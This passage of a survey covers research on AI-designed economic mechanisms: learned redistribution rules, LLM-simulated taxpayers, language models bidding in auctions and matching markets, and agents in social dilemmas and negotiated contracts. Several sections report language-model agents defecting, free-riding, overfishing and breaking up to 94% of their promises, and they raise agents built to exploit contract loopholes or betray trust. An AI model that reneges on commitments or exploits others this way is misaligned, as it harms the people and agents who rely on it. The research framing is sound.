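| Human referees | 244 | 63% |

The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

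The learned rule's closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian rule, which philosophers had already proposed. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players received only 2 or 4 coins each, the learned rule won 47.4% of the votes, which was not reliably different from a tie. So most of the improvement over equal shares was available without machine learning, and the learned threshold added a modest amount in the less unequal groups.

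### A fund that can run out

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round regardless of what happened in the last one. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a shared pool that can run out. In each round, the planner gives some of the pool to four players, who keep as much as they like and return the rest. What they return grows before it rejoins the pool. The planner's goal was to maximize the total amount players kept over the whole game, rather than their votes.

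The researchers tested each of four rules on 40 groups of people, for up to 40 rounds. When players received equal amounts, they returned too little, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5% of games. When the planner paid them in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return after that. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30% of games.

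Under the learned rule, 65% of games lasted to the end, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, with much less inequality. The learned rule was more generous when the pool was full, and it cut off players who returned too little, but only briefly, so they had a chance to recover. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this behaviour. It performed about as well and was more popular with players.

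### Taxing a population of language models

These experiments each needed simulated workers trained for the purpose. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The 100 workers are copies of the model with different earning abilities and life stories based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and another copy of the model acts as planner and adjusts the tax rates in seven brackets. The researchers don't retrain the model. They include past results in each prompt, and the model is supposed to learn from them.

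Welfare depended heavily on the length of the tax year. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, welfare reached only 62% of the best level the researchers found, because workers had no time to adjust. With a 128-step tax year, it reached 90%, and longer years did not improve it further.

Karten and colleagues' planner did worse than Saez's approach, although their abstract claims that it did better. The planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while a version of the Saez approach adapted to the seven brackets raised it by 114%. The Saez approach also did better in a simpler economy with three brackets. In both cases, the researchers started their search for the Saez rates from the planner's solution, which helped the Saez approach somewhat.

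It is also unclear whether the workers resemble people. Their prompts could include direct advice, for instance that working less had lowered utility and so they should work more. A worker that follows such advice is carrying out a search procedure, regardless of the life story in its prompt. In the seven-bracket economy, Llama also classified each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lost a large amount of utility. The entrepreneur was classified as satisfied when told that he would keep 68% of his next dollar, against a target of 65%. Part of the 93% gain may therefore come from taxes that led Llama to classify more workers as satisfied. The researchers didn't compare the workers' responses with those of real taxpayers, and they acknowledge that a different model could change the results.

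### Rules that fit the wrong people

A planner can learn a rule that depends on quirks of the participants it trains with, and that rule may work badly with others. In the investment game, the planner trained on self-interested simulated players learned to ignore the richer player and pay the other three. When real people played, those in the richer position soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less than under the rule trained on human data.

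In both projects, Koster and his colleagues trained their rules on models that imitate people, then tested them on new people. In the shared-pool game, the models closely predicted the results of the human games. But these models learn from how people behaved under old rules, so they may predict behavior poorly under a very different rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a paradox, since finding a good rule requires a good model of how people behave under it, and building that model requires the rule. A later method, HCMD-zero, deals with this by alternating between collecting data and training. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes, trains a new rule on those votes, and tries it on more people. After about seven rounds, its rule beat strong alternatives designed by people.

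People who know that the planner is learning from their behaviour may also try to influence its training, for example by contributing less now in the hope of a more generous rule later. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither the learning process nor the rule it produces is guaranteed to withstand such manipulation.

Testing on people answers the objection only for the game they played. The investment game took under half an hour and paid at most £8, and players received their starting coins by chance. Taxpayers often believe that they have earned their income, and they have years to find ways to avoid paying tax on it. The researchers generally accept this limit. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which extended the AI Economist to a simulation fitted to real data, presents the work as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse its policies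 for actual use. As of March 2025, Curry and colleagues knew of no important mechanism in use that had been designed with very general automated methods. Yahoo used a narrower method, though, and raised its revenue by millions of dollars by optimising a single setting in its advertising auctions.

### Who chooses the objective

Even with better simulations, someone would still have to choose the planner's objective. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez taxes always beat the US federal schedule on weighted utilities, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. The workers and the world were the same under both measures, so a government choosing between the two schedules would be choosing between values. The formula above makes one such value explicit by giving no weight to the richest quarter's spending money, a position few politicians would state openly.

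Koster and colleagues argue that a vote takes this decision away from researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, but the researchers still made part of it. They chose whom to ask, which in the investment game meant people in the UK and US who do paid tasks online. They also chose to count each vote equally, which ignores how much each person gains or loses. A new rule that gives three players one more coin each and costs the fourth player five would win by three votes to one, even though the group would lose two coins.

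Karten and colleagues saw an extreme case when they let three simulated workers elect the planner. Two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

In reply, Koster and colleagues point out that in their game, as in most real distributions of income, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so majority rule is less worrying there. The richer player also had some protection, because the fund shrank when they stopped contributing. A minority whose cooperation the majority doesn't need would not have this protection. They suggest adding safeguards for minorities to the planner's objective, much as constitutions limit what a majority can do. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how much the majority should give up for them, which is the choice the vote was meant to settle.

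Tacchetti and colleagues add that voting on finished rules leaves out much of what makes democratic decisions legitimate, including discussion and elected representatives. People also need to understand a rule before they can argue about it. Koster and colleagues gave the planner in the investment game no memory, so that they could draw its whole rule as a chart. The AI Economist's taxes were much harder to interpret. In the four-worker economy, the highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with the lowest rates in the brackets immediately above and below. Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for them to explain such schedules intuitively.

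## Language models as bidders and applicants in known mechanisms

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian suggested that game theory might describe software agents better than it describes people. Critics had called the theory's view of human behaviour "hyper-rational", but a computer might be able to do the calculations it requires. Varian repeated the claim in *AI and mechanism design* (2023), adding that AI systems don't make the clumsy mistakes that tired people do.

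Researchers can test language models in mechanisms where the best strategy is known. In a second-price auction, for example, the best bid is the bidder's true value, so researchers can measure how far a model's bids stray from it. It is less clear what a designer can infer from the result about interactions where nobody knows the right answer, such as choosing a tax schedule for Gather-Trade-Build.

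### A thousand auctions for $400

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, ran more than 1,000 auctions with OpenAI's GPT-4 models for under $400. They put the cost of one experiment at about $10, compared with over $15,000 for a similar one with people.

In the basic version, three bidders competed for a prize over 15 rounds. In each round, every bidder learned what the prize was worth to them, from $0 to $99, and submitted a sealed bid. They then saw all the bids and could revise their plans. The table compares four payment rules.

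| Format | Who pays | Equilibrium bid if the prize is worth $60 | Bids below value | Bids at value | Bids above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Winner pays own bid | $40 | 82% | 13% | 4% |
| Second-price | Winner pays second-highest bid | $60 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Third-price | Winner pays third-highest bid | $120 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| All-pay | Everyone pays own bid | About $15 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

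In the first-price auction, bidders should bid less than their value. The models generally did, but more than one bid in six was at or above the bidder's value and so could not make a profit. Like people, the models also bid more than the equilibrium amount. The third-price results are harder to interpret because bids could not exceed $99, so bidders with a value of $50 or more could not make the equilibrium bid.

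The second-price auction gives the clearest test, because bidding one's true value is the best strategy there whatever others bid. The models bid their exact value 22% of the time. In a human experiment from 1993, the figure was 27%, counting bids within five cents. But about two thirds of the models' bids were too low, while about two thirds of the human bids were too high. A seller who used the models to predict human bids would therefore probably expect too low a price, even though the rates of truthful bidding were similar.

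When the price rose step by step, the models dropped out at prices an average of $1.83 away from their value, compared with an error of $6.26 for sealed bids. The corresponding figures in Li's experiments with people were $2.48 and $6.52.

Shah and colleagues also auctioned a prize worth the same to everyone, where each bidder saw only an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. Suppose the prize is worth $50 and everyone bids their estimate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. With three bidders, that bid averages $50, so the winner breaks even on average. With six, it averages about $58.60, so the winner loses about $8.60 on average. Bidders can avoid this *winner's curse* by allowing for the winner's estimate usually being too high, but the models did not. As the number of bidders rose from two to six, the typical winner's profit fell and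 losses became more common, as in earlier experiments with people.

In a simulation of eBay with language models as bidders, most winning bids came at the last moment when the auction had a fixed closing time. When late bids extended the auction, winners bid earlier. People behaved similarly on eBay and on Amazon's early auction site, where late bids also extended the auction.

### Which explanations help

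Translating the instructions or changing the currency barely affected the models' bids, but advice about how to think affected them a lot. Asking the models to consider what would happen if they raised or lowered their bids cut the total squared error in second-price auctions by 70%. Telling them that the best strategy was to bid their value cut it by 90%, though some models still tried slightly different bids to test the advice. When the researchers falsely recommended bidding half the value, some models raised their bids in later rounds but never fully recovered from the false advice.

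Describing a rising-price auction to the language models, while still collecting sealed bids, almost eliminated overbidding. Shah and colleagues count this as an improvement, but underbidding increased and the total squared error hardly changed.

In *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) investigated which parts of the reasoning go wrong. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Gemma in second-price auctions with values up to $49, and in deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. They then added short texts to the rules. The table gives averages across the four models. The matching column shows the share of school pairs that students ranked in the wrong order.

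| Change | Average bid minus value | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| List what happens after each outcome | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| State briefly why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Ask where the student would apply after one rejection | Not tested | 7.8% |
| Ask what the others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Ask what the others expect you to do | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Use a rising price or step-by-step matching | −$0.49 | 0.0% |

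Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is misdirected rather than lacking. An honest bidder doesn't need to predict the other bids, but when models tried, their reasoning led them to bid even lower. The effects varied by model. Asking about one rejection raised Gemma's matching error rate from 2.6% to 12.7%, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed.

The auction results don't show exactly which explanation helped, because the list of outcomes ended with a "key insight" that the bid doesn't set the payment, which is also the main point of the statement about safety. In matching, the two explanations were more distinct, and the statement about safety worked better. The perfect score for step-by-step matching is less impressive because the prompt included the model's order of preference, and the model only had to pick its favourite remaining school or confirm whether a named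 school was its favourite.

A large error in a bid may cost the bidder very little. Gemma's sealed bids were $5.30 too low on average. If the prize is worth $30 to a bidder and both rivals bid honestly, bidding $5.30 too low reduces the expected profit only from $3.75 to $3.44, because the mistake matters only when the highest rival bid is between $24.70 and $30. The bidder's regret is low, so an analyst might accept the behaviour as close to equilibrium. But if all three bidders make the same mistake, the seller's average price falls from $24.50 to about $19.

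### Matching five applicants with five places

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* covers more matching procedures, including two meant to improve on deferred acceptance. The three doctors from the residency example can show how these work, except that Ewa now prefers City to Lake.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | City | Lake | Hill |
| Dev | City | Hill | Lake |
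| Ewa | Hill | City | Lake |
| City | Ewa | Cara | Dev |
| Lake | Cara | Ewa | Dev |
| Hill | Dev | Ewa | Cara |

Under deferred acceptance, City keeps Cara and rejects Dev. Dev then displaces Ewa at Hill, Ewa displaces Cara at City, and Cara ends up at Lake. Dev and Ewa would both gain by swapping places, but the resulting match would be unstable because City prefers Cara to Dev and Cara prefers City to Lake.

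*Top trading cycles* allows such swaps. Each applicant points to their favourite hospital, and each hospital points to its favourite applicant. Ewa points to Hill, Hill to Dev, Dev to City and City to Ewa. This closes a loop, so Ewa gets Hill and Dev gets City. The procedure repeats with whoever remains, and Cara gets Lake.

*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* reaches the same result by a different method. It first runs deferred acceptance and identifies applicants who kept someone else out of a place and later lost it themselves. For example, City rejected Dev in favour of Cara and then rejected Cara. The procedure removes City from Cara's list and runs deferred acceptance again. Dev now gets City, Ewa gets Hill, and Cara still gets Lake.

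If everyone is honest, both procedures are efficient for applicants, meaning no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Only top trading cycles is also strategy-proof for applicants, because a false list can change which applications the efficiency-adjusted version removes.

The experiment matched five applicants with five places, described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. It used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five sets of preferences and 100 runs of each combination. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. In a comparison without a matching procedure, agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds.

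Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of runs under every condition. When agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, the result was stable in at most 60% of runs. Letting applicants choose whom to approach worked better, and with one set of preferences GPT's negotiations were efficient in 88% of runs. But a much simpler procedure, in which applicants choose in a random order, was efficient in at least 99% of runs under every condition.

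For two sets of preferences, the researchers could compare the models with people who had received the same instructions. Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the models' lists were truthful, compared with about 55% of people's. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87% and about 70%, so the models were less truthful than under deferred acceptance but people were more truthful. A school board that used the models to predict which procedure would make human applicants more truthful would get the wrong answer.

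Top trading cycles did worse than its strategy-proofness would suggest. Gemini submitted truthful lists in roughly 70% to 90% of cases, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, though GPT was truthful more often under top trading cycles. Dishonest lists also removed the guarantee of efficiency. With two sets of preferences, all three procedures would have been efficient if everyone had been honest, but top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted procedure produced efficient results less often than deferred acceptance. In some versions of the job market, top trading cycles was efficient in fewer than half of the runs. Top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted procedure were still more efficient than deferred acceptance with the preferences where deferred acceptance would have been inefficient even if everyone had been honest.

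The models often misreported their preferences under the simpler *Boston mechanism*, and usually gained from it. This mechanism, once used for the city's public schools, makes each acceptance final immediately. In the example, if Dev listed City first, he would lose it to Cara, find that Ewa had already filled Hill, and end up at Lake, so he would do better to list Hill first. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, the models' misreports often backfired, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible. The researchers suggest that the models either misunderstood the longer rules or reasoned too elaborately about them, but they could not tell which.

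### Markets that behave differently from human ones

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) placed models in an asset market known for producing bubbles among human traders. The asset pays dividends and cash earns interest, so traders can work out what the asset is worth. If the asset pays an average of $0.70 per period and cash earns 5% per period, the asset is worth $14, because $14 in cash would earn the same amount.

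Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, compare six models with the average of 19 human sessions, each lasting 30 periods. The traded asset was worth 14 in every period. Human traders often push the price to about three times its value before it crashes, but the models kept it fairly close to 14. Several showed weak signs of a bubble, but none matched the size or shape of the human one. The models also varied less in their trading strategies than the humans did. Simulations with these models would therefore reveal little about whether a rule prevents bubbles, because few would form even without the rule.

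Henning and Camerer want to adjust the prompts until the models trade more like people. They cite work by Manning and Horton in which prompts based on theory also predicted human behaviour in new games. Testing prompts in new settings is the right approach, because a model adjusted enough could reproduce one known bubble and still predict other markets poorly.

In double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, human traders' prices usually settle near equilibrium, the level at which supply equals demand. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) reports that language models' prices kept fluctuating around the equilibrium of $2.00. A standard measure of deviation from equilibrium rose from 4.17 in the first trading period to 20.00 in the second. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found that model markets converged less well than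 human ones. Varian's prediction therefore looks right for asset pricing and deferred acceptance, but wrong for double auctions. In second-price auctions, models and people bid truthfully about equally often.

### Misunderstanding, wording or recall

If a model departs from the theory because it misunderstands the rules, its errors should increase as the rules become more complicated and decrease when someone explains the rules. The results for top trading cycles and for the statements about safety fit this explanation. In an unfamiliar interaction, a designer could check whether a model understands the rules by asking it, before it plays, what would follow from a few sample moves.

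Wording can also change behaviour when the rules stay the same. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the matching experiment described the places as jobs than when it described them as schools or nurseries. An unfamiliar interaction has no standard wording, so the experimenter must invent it. A designer comparing two rules should therefore describe each in several ways and check whether the same rule performs better every time.

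Models may also recall correct answers instead of working them out. When Varian gave Google's chatbot Bard the old puzzle about taking a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river, it gave a perfect solution, but a web search then turned up the same puzzle with its answer. In the matching experiment, some models named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. The researchers see this as an opportunity, since designers could publish explanations for future models to learn from. But it also means that a model that does well on a famous mechanism may not do as well on an unfamiliar one.

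The GPT-4 models followed the textbook strategy for a second-price auction, bidding their full value, in only 22% of their bids, so recall doesn't fully explain their bidding. A better test would change a well-known game just enough to make the textbook answer wrong. If the winner of Shah and colleagues' auction paid the average of the two highest bids, each of the three bidders would bid four fifths of their value in equilibrium. A model repeating the second-price answer would still bid its full value, while one working from the rules would bid less.

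Such tests will matter more as models improve. The auction and matching studies that named their models used only ones released before 2026, and the researchers ran the newest, GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Zhu and colleagues left out the strongest reasoning models because including them might hide the mistakes they wanted to study. They expect such models to master second-price auctions before long, partly because textbooks give the answer. But two models from 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, performed very differently in Erdogan and colleagues' exchange game, which has no textbook answer.

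## Social dilemmas: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A bidder who works out the best strategy in a second-price auction will bid honestly, which helps the item go to whoever values it most, but an agent who does the same in a social dilemma makes the group worse off. In two 2025 studies, language models built for stronger reasoning cooperated less or became free-riders (cited by Tewolde in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*). A designer usually can't make other people's agents less selfish, but may be able to change the rules so that cooperating is in their interest.

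### Four ways to get a clean kitchen

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide every week whether to clean up after themselves in the kitchen. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cleans | Ben leaves a mess |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana leaves a mess | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Leaving a mess gets Ana 5 instead of 3 if Ben cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. Ben faces the same choice, so both leave a mess and get 1 each. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, with cleaning as cooperation and leaving a mess as defection.

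*Repetition* can help if the flatmates expect to go on living together. Let δ be the chance, each week, that there will be another week. Suppose each of them cleans until somebody leaves a mess, and from then on both leave a mess forever. Ana expects a total of 3/(1 − δ) from cleaning every week. If she leaves a mess now, she gets 5 once and 1 in each later week, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cleaning is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. But this fails if they know which week will be the last. Neither has a reason to clean in that week, so neither loses anything later by leaving a mess the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

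With *reputation*, Ana has a new flatmate every week instead of a permanent one, and each can look up how she treated the others. If every future flatmate learns of a defection and responds by leaving a mess, the calculation is the same as before. If half of all defections are never discovered, δ has to be at least 2/3. Flatmates also need to know why Ana defected. If she left a mess for Raj because he always leaves one, she was helping to punish him, and punishing her for it would discourage that. To tell whether she was punishing him, her next flatmate needs to see Raj's record too, and perhaps the records of people Raj has lived with.

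A *mediator* is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cleans for both flatmates if both delegate, and leaves a mess on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 3 by delegating, 1 by leaving a mess and 0 by cleaning. If Ben doesn't delegate, delegating gets her 1 when he leaves a mess and 5 when he cleans, the most she can get in each case. So she can never do better than to delegate. This works only if the mediator controls what delegators do, since Ana would otherwise delegate and then leave a mess.

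With a *contract*, the flatmates agree on payments that depend on what each does, such as a lone defector paying the other *x*. If Ben cleans, Ana gets 5 − *x* by leaving a mess and 3 by cleaning, so cleaning is better for her when *x* is more than 2. If Ben leaves a mess, she gets *x* by cleaning and 1 by leaving a mess too. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cleaning the dominant strategy, so both clean and neither pays.

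### Six models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these mechanisms using the same models and games. It proves that each mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium, provided, for repetition and reputation, that players give enough weight to future payoffs. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under each mechanism. For example, Ben can refuse to sign the contract. We therefore can't tell from the theory which mechanism will work best in practice.

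The study used four games.

| Game | What players do | All cooperate | All defect | Best payoff from defecting on cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, or don't | 2 each | 1 each | 3 |
| Public goods, three players | Keep 1 point or put it in a fund that grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the lower bidder gains 2 more and the higher bidder loses 2 | 5 each | 2 each | 6 |
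| Trust game | One player invests 4 more points with the other or keeps them. The other quadruples the investment and shares it or keeps it | 10 each | 4 each | 20 |

In the traveller's dilemma, 4 is the best reply to 5, 3 is the best reply to 4, and so on down to 2. In the trust game, only the second player is tempted to cheat, but the first player has no reason to invest if the second will cheat.

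The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels to make the games harder to recognise. They ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. For repetition and reputation, they set δ at 0.8 and showed players the last three rounds. At that δ, a threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in all four games, since the highest minimum is 0.625, in the trust game.

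Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes was selected, but players could still decline to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

The results below are average payoffs, scaled so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for success |
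|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

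That baseline depends on the set-up. In another public goods experiment, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), single-model groups played without communication or a manager. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Claude's groups gave only 10 of their 20 tokens on average, but a designer going by their cooperation rate would conclude that no mechanism was needed.

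Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. Cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game and 81% of those in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder: the success rate was 83% for Claude and between 50% and 67% for the other models. Once a good contract was in force, the remaining decision was easy. Mediators were less reliable because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

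The models' scores vary widely around the average of 0.80. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Scores above 1 are possible because a player can collect payments from others or take advantage of their cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

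### When users switch to the winning model

People will probably replace an agent that earns little with one that earns more. To simulate this, the researchers began with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, selection raised the score to nearly 1. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best performer to second-worst because its opponents had changed.

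This simulation is an empirical game with six strategies, so it can omit an important one, as the supply-chain study omitted blocking. Someone could train a new model to write contracts with loopholes, or to build trust and then betray it at the best moment. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to later work.

Choosing which agent to deploy can also be a social dilemma. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives an example in which two firms choose models to negotiate for them, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both firms choose cheap models and the second adds the tool, for a total payoff of 7.80. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, for a total of 8.14. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47. The second firm's payoff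 falls from 3.90 to 3.85, however, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban.

### Why reputation did badly

In theory, reputation should have worked nearly as well as repetition. But in the experiment, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, which removed the incentive to earn a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Most models other than Gemini also defected heavily in their first public goods and traveller's games, so many agents had bad records from the start.

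The score fell from 0.32 to 0.23 when the models were shown information about their partners' earlier partners, which should have helped them tell a justified punishment from a selfish defection. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, results improved when the models saw fewer past rounds. Results also improved when another round was less likely, although this should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. These results are hard to explain if the models were weighing present gains against future losses.

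Tewolde suggests that reputation was harder for the models to understand. A contract states how the payoffs have changed, whereas a player has to interpret a reputation record and guess what it implies about the next round. He also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. The players had no way to agree on what counted as a bad record, and a system that applied a shared standard might do better. For a marketplace operator, the study suggests that giving AI agents a raw history may not be enough, but it doesn't show that ratings don't work for them.

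People also cooperate less when their partners keep changing. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation was 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the models showed no comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. A designer who used these models to simulate people would miss most of the benefit of keeping partners together.

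### Fisheries and pastures

A shared resource can also run out, as in Koster and colleagues' shared-pool game. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. They can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each take 12, the stock falls to 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, which is too little for everyone to take 12 again.

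All but the most capable models of the time usually exhausted the resource, and even the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The researchers attributed the failures largely to poor foresight. Newer models might overcome that, but the later findings on reasoning models suggest that foresight won't be enough. An agent that can predict the collapse of the fishery may still overfish if it is instructed to maximise its own catch and expects the others to do the same.

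Human communities have managed shared resources for centuries, often without a central authority or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a household could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and a household couldn't quickly increase its supply of winter feed. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, and users could help change the rules. They also tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that began small, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes.

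In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported similar results from the laboratory. Participants who could talk and choose their own system of fines earned close to the maximum possible. When participants could fine one another but not talk, they fined so heavily that the cost consumed much of the benefit.

These findings suggest another explanation for the ranking in CoopEval. Models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, while the researchers fixed the rules for repetition and reputation. Tewolde accepts that mediators and contracts may have succeeded partly because of this procedure. Imposing one of the winning contracts on new players without a vote would help separate the effect of the payments from the effect of choosing them. Ostrom's communities, though, also had to do their own monitoring and punishing, which the software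 in CoopEval did for the players.

### Agents that write their own rules

Early research on contracts between software agents, such as *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), used agents trained by trial and error. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contracts of this kind rule out wasteful outcomes but can divide the gains very unequally. Language models can negotiate the terms in ordinary English, so a designer can also choose the form of the contract.

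*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares different forms of agreement in a board game. Two players cross a grid of 16 squares, and moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Apart from a few green chips, one player starts with only red and the other with only blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. Players can make non-binding promises to supply chips for each other's later moves. Six models played against copies of themselves and broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

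The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model acted as judge and turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the negotiation transcript served as the contract, and the judge decided at each move whether it applied.

Contracts written as code raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the far corner in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a plain-English one. The plain-English contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the players made half as many further deals after signing them. The players needed help with four squares between them, and the average contract covered 2.6. When a model refused a further deal under a plain-English contract, it usually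 claimed that the contract already gave it what it needed.

The form of the contract also affected who gained. On boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts for squares raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. When the players bargained over points, 39% of contracts on such boards promised points to only one of them. These results come from one small game, and most of the models played each board only once under each type of contract.

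Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa have gone further in a project funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Their agents negotiate a contract, write it as a program and put it on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an ARIA interview about the project, Marro says that agents can negotiate in seconds what takes people months, and that the enforcement "cannot be undermined". The interview gives no figures to compare with those of Wyse and colleagues. The contracts have so far involved only two agents, but Marro hopes to extend the approach to groups of up to 1,000 that design their own rules for working together.

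A blockchain can guarantee that Ben pays once the program is told that he left a mess, but it can't inspect the kitchen. All three researchers also contributed to Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, which argues for agents that care about others.

Agents can sometimes make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code. Ana could submit one that cleans if Ben's program is identical to hers and leaves a mess otherwise. Both get 3 if Ben submits the same program, but he gets at most 1 if he submits anything else. The best models predicted how cooperatively human-written programs would behave with more than 85% accuracy. The players still need assurance that the program they read is the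 one that will run.

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, used a separate language model as the designer. It could add statements to the players' instructions and choose the number of rounds of conversation, but it could not change the payoffs. In the game of chicken, each of two drivers wants to stay on course while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is that both stay. The players talked sensibly but often failed to settle who would swerve. Trained players always settled it when the designer was trained for the task, a result that an untrained designer did not achieve.

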